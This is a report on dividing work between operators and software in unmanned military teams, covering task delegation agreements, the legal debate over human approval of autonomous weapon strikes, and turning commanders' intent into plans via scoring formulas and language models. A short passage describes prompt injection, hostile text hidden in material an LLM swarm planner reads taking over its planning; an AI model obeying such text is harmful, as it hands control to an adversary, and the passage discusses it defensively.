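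Suppose six tasks are waiting, each takes the operator about two minutes, and all are due within ten minutes. The operator needs about 12 minutes to do them all, so the last task will be late. Software should take at least one, ideally one that it does nearly as well as a person. Photographing the four sides of a building is a better task to delegate than judging whether the people in a boat are hostile.

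Under the proposal, the operator takes on more tasks when the load is light, including some that software could do well. This keeps the operator familiar with the situation, less likely to become complacent about the rest of the automation, and better prepared to take over than someone who has done nothing for an hour.

The software needs a way to measure the operator's attention. The simplest is to check how far the queue has fallen behind, for example by counting recently missed deadlines. More advanced versions could use the operator's actions or physiological signals. The researchers had not yet worked out what balance of risk and attention would keep an operator properly aware of the situation, and planned to start experiments in late 2015. Without those values, the measure is a reasonable idea about how to assign work, but a commander can't yet use it to decide when to hand over a particular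 task.

*Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combined experiments from 2000 to 2025 on work that people share with adaptive automation. Such automation reliably reduced workload, with moderate gains in performance and safety. However, the paper also reports that switching in response to performance can damage trust or narrow people's attention if it is opaque or badly timed. Missed deadlines are a measure of performance, and they register only after the operator has fallen behind. Looking ahead at the queue, as in the example above, would give an earlier warning. Showing the switch in the task manager would make it at least somewhat less opaque.

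The proposal also limits the software to tasks the operator has agreed it can take, however overloaded the operator is. A pure workload score lacks this important safeguard.

### One task under three agreements

A working agreement sets out in advance which tasks the software may do alone, which need approval and which are left to the person. It can also state the conditions for each permission. The idea comes from agreements between people, such as the letters of agreement that settle how neighbouring air traffic control centres will work together.

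An agreement is useful because the operator and the software have different information and reach decisions differently. Neither can easily inspect the other's reasoning during a mission, but both can refer to the agreement. The designers also believe that operators will trust the software more if they can predict what it will do.

Imagine that a ground vehicle drives behind a hill and loses its radio link to the base. An aircraft could circle overhead and relay the signal. The same task plays out differently under each setting:

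- *Automatic.* The software selects an aircraft, sends it and lists the relay in its own queue. Contact returns as soon as the aircraft is in position. If the aircraft came from the flight line, though, the operator may discover the gap in coverage only afterwards.
- *Approval needed.* The software prepares the same plan and puts a request in the operator's queue. The operator can check what the aircraft would leave unwatched before clicking. Meanwhile the vehicle stays out of contact, and the request has to compete with everything else in the queue.
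- *Human only.* The software may report the lost link, but it doesn't start a relay. The operator decides whether to have one at all and calls the play. This makes sense if a circling aircraft would give away the vehicle's position, or if the vehicle will be back in range in a minute anyway.

A task can also be automatic under some conditions and need approval under others. For example, the relay could be automatic as long as the flight line stays covered and the aircraft has plenty of fuel, and need approval otherwise. The agreement should also specify, for each task, what happens if nobody answers a request for approval.

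If an operator sets every task to automatic, the result is very close to the autonomic controller that Lange and colleagues proposed. The difference is that under delegation someone has to grant permission for each task and can withdraw it.

For the same reason, the IMPACT researchers included an override that lets the operator set the agreement aside and take full control. They thought this necessary where law or ethics makes a person responsible, and wherever the software's model of the situation is known to be inadequate. However, people who can always take over may rely on good automation less than they should.

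### Is the agreement worth the trouble?

The task manager's designers concede that letting the operator set permissions for who does what adds to the operator's workload. The operator also has to learn the system. Training for the second IMPACT experiment took a full day, although it covered much more than the division of work.

One reply is that the operator can do most of this before the mission, when there is more time. The study with 24 participants offers some support. Each participant worked under two arrangements, one in which they supervised the teammate and drove the division of work, and one in which the two worked as a team and their roles determined who did what. Across four 30-minute trials at two levels of difficulty, the teams with set roles did better on every performance measure and the participants had a lower workload.

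This result favours agreeing on roles beforehand over having the operator assign every task personally. It held up reasonably well with software teammates, as teams with one performed no differently overall from those with a human teammate. However, people communicated more with human teammates and rated them as more trustworthy and reliable. The study compared ways of organising a team, so it can't show how a working agreement should divide tasks.

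Giving the operator more choice does not always help. When Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, let people choose how much the software explained, they used the software no more accurately than with a fixed setting. Permissions may be different, but a short agreement with sensible defaults seems likely to work better than a long list of options the operator must set for every mission.

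The harder objection is that an agreement may not suit later circumstances, such as when a task comes up that nobody listed. The designers expected this and left new tasks to the operator, assuming that people are more flexible than software. They also wanted the software to learn new tasks from the operator's actions and corrections. That depends on the operator making the effort to teach it, which is least likely under stress.

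A task on the list can cause more trouble, because the software already has permission to do it. If the relay is set to automatic and the base then learns that the enemy is tracking radio signals, the software will keep sending relay aircraft until somebody changes the setting. A condition in the agreement could prevent this only if its author anticipated radio tracking, and the override helps only if the operator notices in time.

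*Designing by Degree* argues that teams have to adapt how they divide tasks as they work, while preserving safety, accountability and the operator's understanding. It recommends team design patterns, which are reusable solutions to common problems in sharing work with automation. For an unmanned team, one such pattern might be a second agreement, prepared in advance, that the operator can switch to with a single command when the threat changes. This would take much less attention than revising permissions one at a time, though the operator would still have to recognise when to switch.

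No agreement will anticipate everything, so it makes sense to choose each setting based on what happens if it is wrong. An aircraft that relays a signal unnecessarily wastes some fuel and leaves a gap for a few minutes, but the operator can call it back, so automatic is a reasonable default for that task. That default is much harder to defend for a task that nobody can undo, such as firing a weapon.

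## Must a person approve each attack?

An attack on the wrong truck cannot be undone, unlike a decision by the software to send out a relay aircraft unnecessarily. Some lawyers, governments and campaigners want a person to judge each attack in its actual circumstances. Some military researchers think people can exercise that judgement beforehand, through orders, limits of place and time, and testing. American policy does not rule out this approach.

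The two sides are closer than these descriptions suggest. Ships have automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles while a sailor supervises, and even the critics do not demand a separate approval for each shot. No one in the second group proposes sending out armed vehicles without a human decision. The two sides disagree about how much may change between the last human judgement and the moment the weapon fires.

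### Judgement in the circumstances

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, makes the legal case for the first view in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). An autonomous weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general target profile, such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle. The person who activates it does not choose the particular object and probably will not know exactly when or where it will strike. But the law places its duties on people, and some of the rules on precautions expressly address "those who plan or decide upon an attack." Software may do technical work for these people, but the ICRC holds that they must decide for themselves whether the attack is lawful.

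Distinction, the duty to attack only combatants and military objectives, is hard to reduce to a profile because whether a person may be attacked can depend on why they are acting. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. A thief who wants the weapons for personal gain remains protected from attack, while one who takes them to help the enemy loses that protection during the theft. A sensor might record the same movements in both cases. Surrender is also hard to recognize. Some states treat a white flag as surrender and others as a request to talk, and sensor readings of a soldier putting down a rifle may closely resemble those of one about to raise it.

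Equipment is often easier to classify. A tank or a military radar is a military objective by nature and usually stays one. A hotel, a bridge or a civilian lorry becomes one only through its location, purpose or use, and may stop being one within the hour. A lorry that an army borrows to take soldiers to the front is a lawful target only while the army is using it that way. The ICRC warns that a weapon set to recognise the utility trucks soldiers drive could also strike similar trucks carrying fleeing civilians.

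Proportionality is also hard to judge in advance, because both the civilian harm and the military advantage depend on the time and place of the strike. Destroying a bridge may be very useful before an enemy column reaches it and almost useless after the column has crossed. The number of civilians on the bridge will change over the same period. Someone who orders the strike hours earlier can only estimate the harm and the advantage.

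The rules on precautions provide the most direct argument for human judgement close to the time of attack. Commanders must keep their information up to date until launch and, where feasible, during the attack. They must also call off an unlawful attack if they feasibly can. The ICRC concludes that instructions given in advance cannot be sufficient precautions by themselves, and that a built-in shutdown mechanism does not fulfil the duty either. If another usable weapon would let a person intervene before the strike, the law may require the commander to choose it.

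Even so, the ICRC does not require a person to approve every strike. It treats each selection and engagement of a target as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon. That person must therefore be satisfied that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, anywhere in the area and for as long as the weapon is active, allowing for foreseeable changes. Other lawyers define an attack differently. If the whole operation counted as one attack, a commander could "approve each attack" with a single decision at launch.

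A person can assess every possible strike only if there are few of them. The ICRC therefore wants a treaty to confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, keep them away from civilians and limit the duration, area and number of strikes. *Autonomous weapons*, an earlier ICRC recommendation, lists enabling human judgement "in relation to a specific attack" among the purposes of such limits. The treaty would also require supervision and a way to deactivate the weapon, as far as feasible. It would ban autonomous weapons that target people, so only a person could choose a human target.

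The ICRC also proposes banning weapons whose effects the user cannot adequately understand, predict and explain. It considers machine learning and certain swarm technologies likely to have such effects. The patrol vehicles that puzzled Lange and colleagues were unarmed, but under the proposal a commander could not lawfully activate an armed team that was equally hard to understand.

The ICRC supports its position with the history of landmines, which it regards as rudimentary autonomous weapons because the victim sets them off. Governments restricted mines in 1980 and tightened the rules in 1996, adding measures such as fencing, monitoring and limits on how long they could remain active. Most then decided this was not enough and banned anti-personnel mines in 1997. The precedent shows that advance limits can fail to protect civilians. But a mine has much cruder sensors than a modern drone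 and can lie in the ground for years, so the precedent is weaker evidence against a weapon that operates for twenty minutes under supervision.

### Meaningful human control

Many governments want binding rules. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort at the UN talks that November. Most participating governments thought the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. The coalition had already endorsed the main parts of the ICRC's plan in *ICRC calls for new legal rules to address autonomy in weapons systems*.

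These groups all demand "meaningful human control", the requirement that people keep real influence over a weapon's effects and responsibility for them. The ICRC put the phrase in the title of *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement it issued during the conference. The principle is easy to support but harder to apply as a rule. For example, a commander who drew the boundary of an operation yesterday has some control over it, but the phrase alone does not establish whether that is enough.

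*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UN's group of experts on autonomous weapons has since moved to the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The new wording reflects the ICRC's concern with circumstances, but a government could also use it to argue that very little control is appropriate in some contexts.

### Judgement exercised beforehand

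The case for deciding in advance starts from the fact that an operator deciding on the spot may have no time to think. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) discusses the requirement that a person who authorises lethal force must have enough time to deliberate. Training can speed up habitual responses but not careful reasoning, and an operator with a few seconds to approve a shot at an incoming missile can hardly deliberate. On very slow missions the problem is attention, which nobody can sustain while an underwater vehicle crosses an ocean at a few knots. Large teams add a third difficulty, because one person must answer for many vehicles acting at once.

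Devitt proposes an advance control directive, modelled on the advance care directives in which people state what treatment they want if they can no longer decide for themselves. People with the necessary authority would consult experts and choose, without time pressure, what an autonomous system may do in future situations. They would first rehearse those situations in simulations, where a fast system would run in slow motion so that people could examine each decision, a slow one would be sped up, and a swarm would face many different risks. The finished directive would be an explicit contract that investigators could examine after an incident.

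This is in effect a working agreement for the use of force. Unlike a hurried approval, it allows several people to debate a difficult case in advance. The people who sign it would need to be confident that the system can identify legitimate targets and that humans will be accountable for its use.

Devitt offers a method for writing such contracts but does not specify the legal requirements or operational limits they should contain. The chapter also leaves open whether autonomous systems can be predictable enough, and accepts that a contract may not explain behaviour that emerges unexpectedly. Another weakness of the medical comparison is that patients make decisions about their own bodies, while an attack can harm civilians who have agreed to nothing. A doctor is also usually present when a medical directive takes effect, but in a war zone there may be nobody at the scene who can tell that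 the directive no longer fits.

Hepworth and colleagues reach a similar position from military doctrine. They consider meaningful human control too limiting because it assumes machines with little autonomy and a person who micromanages them. They argue that the human role should move from control to command as robots become more capable. Their model is mission command, in which a leader states the intent, sets the acceptable risk and defines the outcome, then trusts subordinates to decide how to achieve it. Many Western armed forces say they follow this approach, and Willard's preference for intervening as little as possible is close to it.

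The comparison explains how a commander can remain responsible without approving every action, as commanders of human troops do. But mission command has always left judgement to a person at the scene, such as a sergeant or captain who can see who is coming down the road. Whether software could fill that role is doubtful. Even Hepworth and colleagues rate machines' ability to meet several principles of mission command as "Yes and No", depending on the context. They also list monitoring the situation and progress as one of mission command's four functions, and a commander can't do that when the radio link is broken.

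### What the US directive requires

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, is the main official text that allows for judgement in advance. Designers must make sure that the people who command or operate a weapon can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to its use of force. The policy section adds several more specific requirements:

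- Developers must test hardware and software rigorously, under realistic conditions and against an enemy who adapts.
- A weapon must complete its engagements within a time frame, an area and other relevant constraints that match the intentions of the commander and operator. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing.
- Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and follow clear procedures for switching functions on and off.
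- Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must do so again before the armed forces field it. A substantial change to its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets can make a new review necessary.
- The people who authorise or operate the weapon must take appropriate care, besides obeying the law and their orders.

The policy section does not require a person to approve each target. The directive provides a way to approve autonomous weapons, which by definition need no such approval once someone has activated them. The senior officials approve a type of weapon and its intended use. Someone else decides on each attack, and may do so well before the weapon finds a target. The policy section also contains no general ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and no general rule that civilians must be absent.

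Some weapons do not need the senior review. One exemption covers supervised systems that intercept sudden or massed attacks on bases or crewed vessels and vehicles, and another covers supervised systems that defend unmanned vehicles on operations. Both apply only to "materiel" targets, meaning equipment, so a team that selected people as targets could not qualify. At the simulated base, a gun that shot down incoming drones while an operator watched probably could. Unarmed patrol vehicles fall outside the directive.

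The Arms Control Association observed that the 2023 revision again failed to explain what level of judgement is "appropriate", and Human Rights Watch (2023) called this a missed opportunity. There is a reasonable argument for some flexibility, because a missile-defence gun and a drone that searches for vehicles need different kinds of supervision. But the word gives a commander very little help in deciding whether an order given earlier in the day is still good enough.

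The revision mostly clarified the approval process and, according to Breaking Defense, imposed no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. No newer version appears to have replaced it by early December 2026. The definitions remained in dispute, and Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complained that no one could agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on Pentagon guidance for a new command that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier.

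### The UN talks of November 2026

International law is unlikely to settle the question soon. The 128 parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons decide by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal. Their review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Jurist reports that the parties instead gave the group of experts 2027 and 2028 to work out an "instrument", and postponed deciding whether it would be binding.

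The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia maintained that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. Løvold (2026), who favours a treaty, gives a specific account of the last night in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. A clear majority had earlier supported negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. At about two in the morning, the draft still committed states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

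The Swiss government, whose ambassador presided, defended the result as a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate. Three days later its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, told the UN Security Council that no weapon should put the conduct of hostilities beyond human control (*ICRC president*, 2026).

Russia's legal argument is partly right, since the ICRC derives many of its proposed limits from existing law. But governments disagree about what this law requires of autonomous weapons. Until they agree on something more specific, a commander has to work with the general rules and national policies such as the US directive. Some states may pursue a treaty elsewhere, as Løvold recommends, but it would not bind governments that refused to join.

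### A target inside a drawn area

In September 2026, *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reported that a Swedish drone had selected and bombed a target. A person had drawn the map it relied on and set a geographical limit, but had not chosen the target.

Someone who accepts that human judgement can be exercised before an attack could regard drawing the map as the decisive human act. The person drawing it has time to study the ground and can exclude a village or a hospital. The map provides one of the limits the US directive requires, but the directive also requires a time frame and realistic testing.

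For the ICRC, a commander with a map of the area would also need to know what kinds of object the drone could attack, how long it would remain active, whether civilians could be inside the area and whether anyone could stop the drone. If the area were empty desert containing only enemy tanks, both sides of the debate might accept the mission. They would probably disagree if it included a road into a town, because the people inside the area would change during the mission.

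### A team that loses contact

Suppose an armed team receives orders at noon to destroy enemy rocket launchers in a valley before two o'clock. At noon the valley contains no civilians. The team loses its radio link at 12:20, so nobody at the base can call off the attack when several families drive into the valley at 12:40.

The ICRC would look first at the decision made at noon. Traffic on a road is foreseeable, so the commander should have allowed for it before activating the weapons. The lost link is a poor excuse for not cancelling the attack. Although commanders need to take only feasible precautions, and cancelling by radio was no longer possible, the ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon cannot justify omitting precautions that another available weapon would have allowed. A remotely controlled aircraft that needed a person's approval to fire would not have fired after the link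 failed.

The ICRC wants a weapon to destroy or neutralise itself where people cannot supervise and deactivate it. The proposed backup mechanism would stop the weapon working as an autonomous weapon once it no longer serves its military purpose. In this mission that could happen as late as two o'clock, long after the families have arrived. The safest rule would disarm the team as soon as it lost contact.

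With an advance control directive, the planners would have considered this situation before the mission. They might have told the team to stop immediately, to continue for a fixed time, or to attack only if its sensors found no civilians nearby. The last option is easy to write but depends on software that can check for civilians reliably. Like every working agreement, it also covers only the dangers that somebody thought of.

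The outcome is less certain under the US directive. If the team cannot complete the engagement within its constraints, it must stop or ask the operator, and without a radio it can only stop. But the families' arrival triggers this rule only if the absence of civilians is one of the constraints and the vehicles can detect the change. Losing contact would not by itself trigger the rule if the team could still finish in the right place and on time.

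Stopping is also risky, because the launchers might survive and fire on the base. An enemy who knew that the team disarmed without a signal would have a good reason to jam the signal. These risks are the best argument for letting the team continue, but the argument isn't persuasive here because the valley has a road.

The two views can be partly reconciled by giving the judgement made at noon an expiry time. If the area is empty, the nearest civilians are a distance *d* away, and they can travel no faster than *v*, the area will stay empty for at least *d*/*v*. With civilians 30 kilometres away and a top speed of 60 kilometres per hour, this gives:

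30 ÷ 60 = 0.5 hours, or 30 minutes.

The order would then expire at 12:30. The team could continue for ten minutes after losing contact, but it would have to stop before the families arrived. While the link worked, an operator could check the roads again and extend the permission from the time of the new observation. The weapons' effects would also have to stay inside the area. The calculation would be wrong if the first search had missed a shepherd or a family in a farmhouse.

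The calculation also shows why different targets need different rules. A missile flying towards a ship will remain a lawful target for the few seconds it takes to shoot it down, so a supervised gun does not need separate approval for each shot. The road into the valley may justify an order that lasts half an hour. When the target is a person, no distance is short enough to make approval in advance safe, because a soldier can surrender or be wounded at any moment. Someone therefore has to judge that attack as it happens, and if the team has lost contact, it should not fire.

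## Can a commander's intent be written down for a machine?

A team that has lost contact can follow only the orders it already has, so it matters a lot how well those orders express what the commander wanted. This problem falls under alignment, the first of Willard's six tasks, which requires every decision to serve the mission and the commander's intent. AI researchers use "alignment" more broadly to mean getting an AI system to pursue what people want.

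A vehicle can obey an order and still fail to serve the commander's intent. Suppose the commander sends an aircraft to watch a road because a supply convoy will use it in the afternoon. If the convoy takes another road, watching the first one no longer serves the order's purpose. A pilot who knew about the convoy would probably call in and ask. Mission command, which Hepworth and colleagues took as their model for meaningful human command, relies on subordinates who know the purpose well enough to do this.

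Some parts of the intent are easier to write down than others. A programmer can turn the sequence into a list of steps and the end state into a condition that software can check, such as having photographs of all four sides of a building. Priorities can be expressed as numbers, with some difficulty. The purpose is the hardest part to encode because it matters most in situations that the order does not describe.

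### Priorities as a weighted score

Planning software usually represents priorities with a utility function, as Lange and colleagues intended Rainbow to do. The designer picks a few measurable quantities, puts each on a scale from 0 to 1 and gives each a weight. For each plan, the software multiplies every quantity by its weight and adds the results. It prefers the plan with the highest total.

Take two patrol plans for the base. Plan A covers 0.95 of the area and leaves the vehicles with 0.40 of their fuel. Plan B covers only 0.80 but leaves 0.70 of the fuel. The better plan depends on the weights:

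| Weight of coverage | Weight of fuel | Score of plan A | Score of plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.665 + 0.120 = 0.785 | 0.560 + 0.210 = 0.770 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.570 + 0.160 = 0.730 | 0.480 + 0.280 = 0.760 |

Both sets of weights are consistent with a commander's statement that coverage matters more than fuel. The preferred plan changes when coverage has a weight of exactly two thirds, which is the weight implied by calling coverage "twice as important" as fuel. At that weight, both plans score about 0.767.

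The weights also mean little without the scales used for scoring. Suppose the vehicles need 0.30 of a tank to get home, so the designer counts only the fuel above that reserve. Plan A's fuel score drops to 0.10 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.14, and plan B's to 0.40 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.57. With the original weights of 0.7 and 0.3, plan B now wins by 0.731 to 0.708, although neither the plans nor the stated priorities have changed.

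Another problem is that a weighted sum lets a surplus of one thing make up for a shortage of another. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, a plan that covers only 0.60 of the area but leaves every tank full scores 0.76, the same as plan B. A commander who would never leave two fifths of the base unwatched also needs a constraint, such as a minimum coverage of 0.80, that applies no matter how much fuel a plan saves.

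### Purposes that nobody stated

Even with good weights and constraints, the formula includes only what somebody thought to put in it. The commander may want to save fuel because the aircraft might have to escort an evacuation at dusk, and fuel left at midnight would then be worth much less. Or plan A may send aircraft low over a village whose leaders the commander is meeting the next day and hopes to win over. A programmer could add a term for noise over the village, but only after someone had mentioned the meeting.

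Clare, Cummings and colleagues, in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, call planning algorithms "brittle" because it is hard to put a person's whole objective into a formula, as the developers of a scheduler for US Air Force satellites found. People probably do not value twice as much of something twice as highly, and the algorithm lacks some of the information they use. Hanson and colleagues similarly found that people planning routes for several unmanned aircraft thought mostly about overall goals and tactics, and much less about optimising numbers.

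In another experiment that Clare and colleagues describe, six people planned missions with software that scored each plan. They were encouraged to maximise the value of the targets and minimise the time taken. The best plans by those two measures came from the version that did not let people change the scoring formula. But participants said afterwards that they had also considered factors such as risk, so some of the plans that seemed worse may have been better by their own standards. A score that leaves out risk cannot show whether they were.

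### Letting operators change the weights

Clare and colleagues tested what happens when operators can change the weights during a mission. Their 30 participants were students and researchers, only one of whom had military experience. Each supervised four simulated vehicles, one of them armed, in an area with ten hidden, moving targets. Software divided the work, but only the operator could identify a target or approve a weapon launch.

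Ten people used a planner with a fixed formula. Another ten could choose one top priority at a time from five goals: covering new ground, carrying out the operator's own search tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets and saving fuel. The remaining ten could select any combination of the five. A selected goal had a weight of 1 and an unselected one 0.05, except that destroying hostile targets had a weight of 0 when unselected, so that the planner would not schedule attacks without the operator's permission.

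Everyone completed two 20-minute missions. The orders stayed the same throughout one. In the other, new rules of engagement arrived every five minutes. The first order was to search widely and destroy nothing, and the last was to destroy all hostile targets.

Changing the weights made no significant difference to overall performance. The three groups searched similar areas and found, tracked and destroyed similar numbers of targets. Adjustable weights did seem to help people keep track of the mission. When messages revealed whether unknown targets were hostile or friendly, both groups with adjustable weights relabelled the targets more accurately than the group with the fixed formula. People who could tick several goals also answered more questions about the mission correctly than the fixed-formula group, but the difference was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057).

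The extra control did not measurably add to the workload. All three groups were busy for about the same share of the time and felt about equally busy. During the mission with changing orders, people who could tick several goals answered two of the messages faster than those with the fixed formula. They also rated their own performance and confidence highest. They changed their settings about 12 times per mission, compared with about 28 for people limited to one goal.

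Users of the one-goal menu found the most targets in the first five minutes of the changing mission, when searching was the top priority. But three of them destroyed a hostile target during the first ten minutes, when the rules forbade it, and nobody in the other groups did. The software was following instructions, since the planner scheduled attacks only if the operator selected that goal, and the operator also had to approve the launch. Clare and colleagues think the constant switching probably made mistakes more likely. It could also be chance, since three people picked at random from the 30 would all belong to the same group about 9% of the time.

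A bigger limitation is that the five goals closely matched both the orders and the measures used to judge performance. The experiment shows how well people can pass on priorities that a designer has anticipated, which is the easier part of expressing intent. Even then, the menu was too crude for one set of orders, which ranked tracking first, saving fuel second and destroying targets third, because every ticked goal counted equally. One participant with this menu complained, "I felt like I had to trick it into doing things."

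### From a spoken order to a plan

Language models could let commanders give orders in ordinary words instead of choosing from such menus. In a typical design, speech recognition turns the order into text and a language model rewrites it in a format other software can use. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026) describes a common division of labour for reconnaissance teams, in which the language model interprets the commander's intent, allocates tasks and replans after losses, while conventional controllers handle navigation and keep the vehicles from colliding.

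In *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models*, Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues (2026) measured how often their system misinterprets spoken orders. The system turns an order such as "Drone three, inspect the north gate" into an action, a target, any further details and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The model must choose from 13 actions and a short list of drones and teams, or mark the order as unknown. The researchers generated spoken orders in 11 accents, left out the target about 15% of the time to imitate an overloaded operator, and played the recordings to the system with and without background noise.

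The model got both the action and the target right in 70.5% of cases with clean sound and 62.9% with noise. It had been instructed to look out for mishearings, such as "drone too" for "drone two". Without those instructions, it was right in only 50.6% of cases with clean sound and 42.5% with noise.

Ameri and colleagues added several checks to keep such errors from reaching the vehicles. The software rejects an order that the drone cannot carry out in its current state, such as landing when it is already on the ground. It asks the operator to repeat the order if confidence is low and to confirm it if confidence is moderate. Correcting a mishearing lowers the confidence by at least 0.1. Critical orders, such as aborting the mission, need confirmation even at high confidence.

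These are sensible checks, but the confidence score comes from the same model that interprets the order, so an ordinary order that the model misreads with a high confidence score still goes through. Requiring confirmation prevents accidental aborts, but it also delays a deliberate abort, which may be the most urgent order of the mission.

*CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026) uses a language model to write a whole plan as a behaviour tree, a branching structure of simple actions and conditions. A filter first rejects unsafe requests. The model then receives a list of permitted actions, and a separate program discards any plan that is malformed or contains an action not on the list. On 50 test orders, the chosen model produced no valid plans unless the prompt included a worked example. After extra training on 2,063 pairs of orders and plans, it produced valid plans for 72% of the orders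 without an example and 98% with two.

A plan is valid here if the robots could run it, but it may still be the wrong plan. In one of Majeed and Majid's scenarios, the robots must detect a target and stop after reaching it. A plan in which the robots stopped first and looked for the target afterwards could pass the format check, because it would use the same permitted actions in a different order.

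Larger models can take on more of the planning. MIT Lincoln Laboratory built a team of three AI agents, one to manage the work, one to look up information and one to draw the route. From a written request, they planned a flight from a Texas airfield to the Rio Grande, seven miles along the river and back, that avoided no-fly zones and stayed within altitude limits. The laboratory describes only this one test, so the error rate is unknown. The developer could not get a smaller, cheaper model to do the job. *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm* (2026) compared six language models on four drone missions and likewise found that smaller or faster models struggled with long missions. It concludes that language models need a dedicated layer of software around them to carry out missions reliably.

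*UAVGENT* (2026) comes closest to automating alignment. A language model turns the user's instruction into a drone formation and stores a summary of the intent, including whether the drones should hold fixed positions, follow a target or search. During the mission, a language model compares the drones' positions with this summary and corrects them if they no longer match. But the summary is already an interpretation of the instruction, and it may be wrong. If the model took "stay with the truck" to mean staying where the truck was parked, every later check would approve the drones' positions even after the truck drove off.

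An enemy could also exploit the interpreter. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (July 2026) warns of prompt injection, in which hostile text hidden in material the language model reads takes over its planning. This is a strong reason to keep limits on weapons and airspace in separate software that the model cannot rewrite.

A drawing avoids some of these problems. In *Integrating Human-Robot Teaming Dynamics into Mission Planning Tools for Transparent Tactics*, Aldridge, Errico and colleagues asked 22 people at the US Military Academy to move four simulated robots across a field in a wedge formation. The plan was a map with three phase lines, where the team had to stop and report. Participants did this twice, once placing a separate waypoint for every robot and once placing a single waypoint per line for the whole team, which then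 kept formation by itself.

With the single waypoints, the robots kept a perfect formation, scoring 12 points compared with an average of 9.45 when participants placed every robot. Participants also answered more questions about the situation correctly, 92.8% compared with 87.6%. Completion times and workload were similar. The mission was very simple. A line on a map leaves less room for misunderstanding about place and sequence than a spoken order over engine noise, but it doesn't show why the team should cross the field.

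### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator

The Pentagon wants commanders to be able to direct a mixed fleet with plain-language orders. On 13 January 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), its office for bringing in commercial technology, launched a $100 million prize challenge with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. DIU (2026) asked companies to prototype an Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software that turns a commander's speech, text or touch into instructions for many kinds of vehicle. The work got harder each round, and companies had to complete one round to reach the next.

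Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who directed the warfare group, wanted people to give orders that express "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities." This list is close to the military definition of intent, but it leaves out purpose, which a well-described effect may partly convey.

One sample order in Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* tells the vehicles to hold position, save battery and await further orders unless a threat crosses a line called Bravo. The order doesn't define a threat or specify what the vehicles should do once one has crossed. A human crew that knew the purpose of its mission could probably fill both gaps. Software would have to pick an interpretation or query an operator, and DIU's guidance to companies allows for times when jamming or terrain blocks communication. The guidance also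 requires the display to show realistically what communication is available, to prevent "false assumptions of control."

Companies seem to differ in how much they let their language models do. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that OpenAI's technology would only translate spoken commands into digital instructions and would have no part in operating the swarm, integrating weapons or deciding on targets. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms* reports that SpaceX and xAI were working on the entire project, whose later phases include acquiring and engaging targets. Several defence officials wanted to confine generative AI to translation, but DIU's launch announcement contains no such restriction. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest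 During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports that Anthropic also submitted a proposal while it was negotiating with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models.

Restricting a model to translating orders limits its authority only if it has few instructions to choose from. Ameri and colleagues' model could at worst pick the wrong one of 13 actions, none of which was an attack. But suppose an officer says "keep that boat away from the pier" and the available instructions include following the boat, blocking it, warning it and firing on it. A model that translates the order into one of these is making a tactical decision.

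On 19 November 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had advanced the programme and would publish the results once the challenge was complete (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026). It appears to have published none by early December, although the original schedule was about six months long. For now, the small experiments provide better evidence than the Orchestrator of how often such software misinterprets an order.

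### The choices that stay with the commander

Software can calculate how well each plan meets a goal, but it cannot work out from its measurements what the operation is for. The commander has to decide that, how much of one aim to give up for another, and which limits must never be broken. The commander also has to recognise when the purpose no longer applies, as when the convoy took another road. The controller can report such a change if somebody has given it information about the convoy.

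Commanders need not express these choices as numbers. Few people could say whether coverage deserves a weight of 0.6 or 0.7, but most commanders could say which of two plans they prefer. The software could work out weights that fit several such choices and show the commander the result. When the top two plans score almost the same, it should show both and explain what each gives up, because a small error in the weights could reverse their ranking.

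If someone else is the operator, the commander must also decide which priorities the operator may change. Letting the operator trade coverage against fuel seems reasonable, and the MIT experiment suggests that doing so takes little effort. But the setting that permits attacks should stay locked until the rules of engagement allow them, because the three violations happened even though the planner's default was not to attack.

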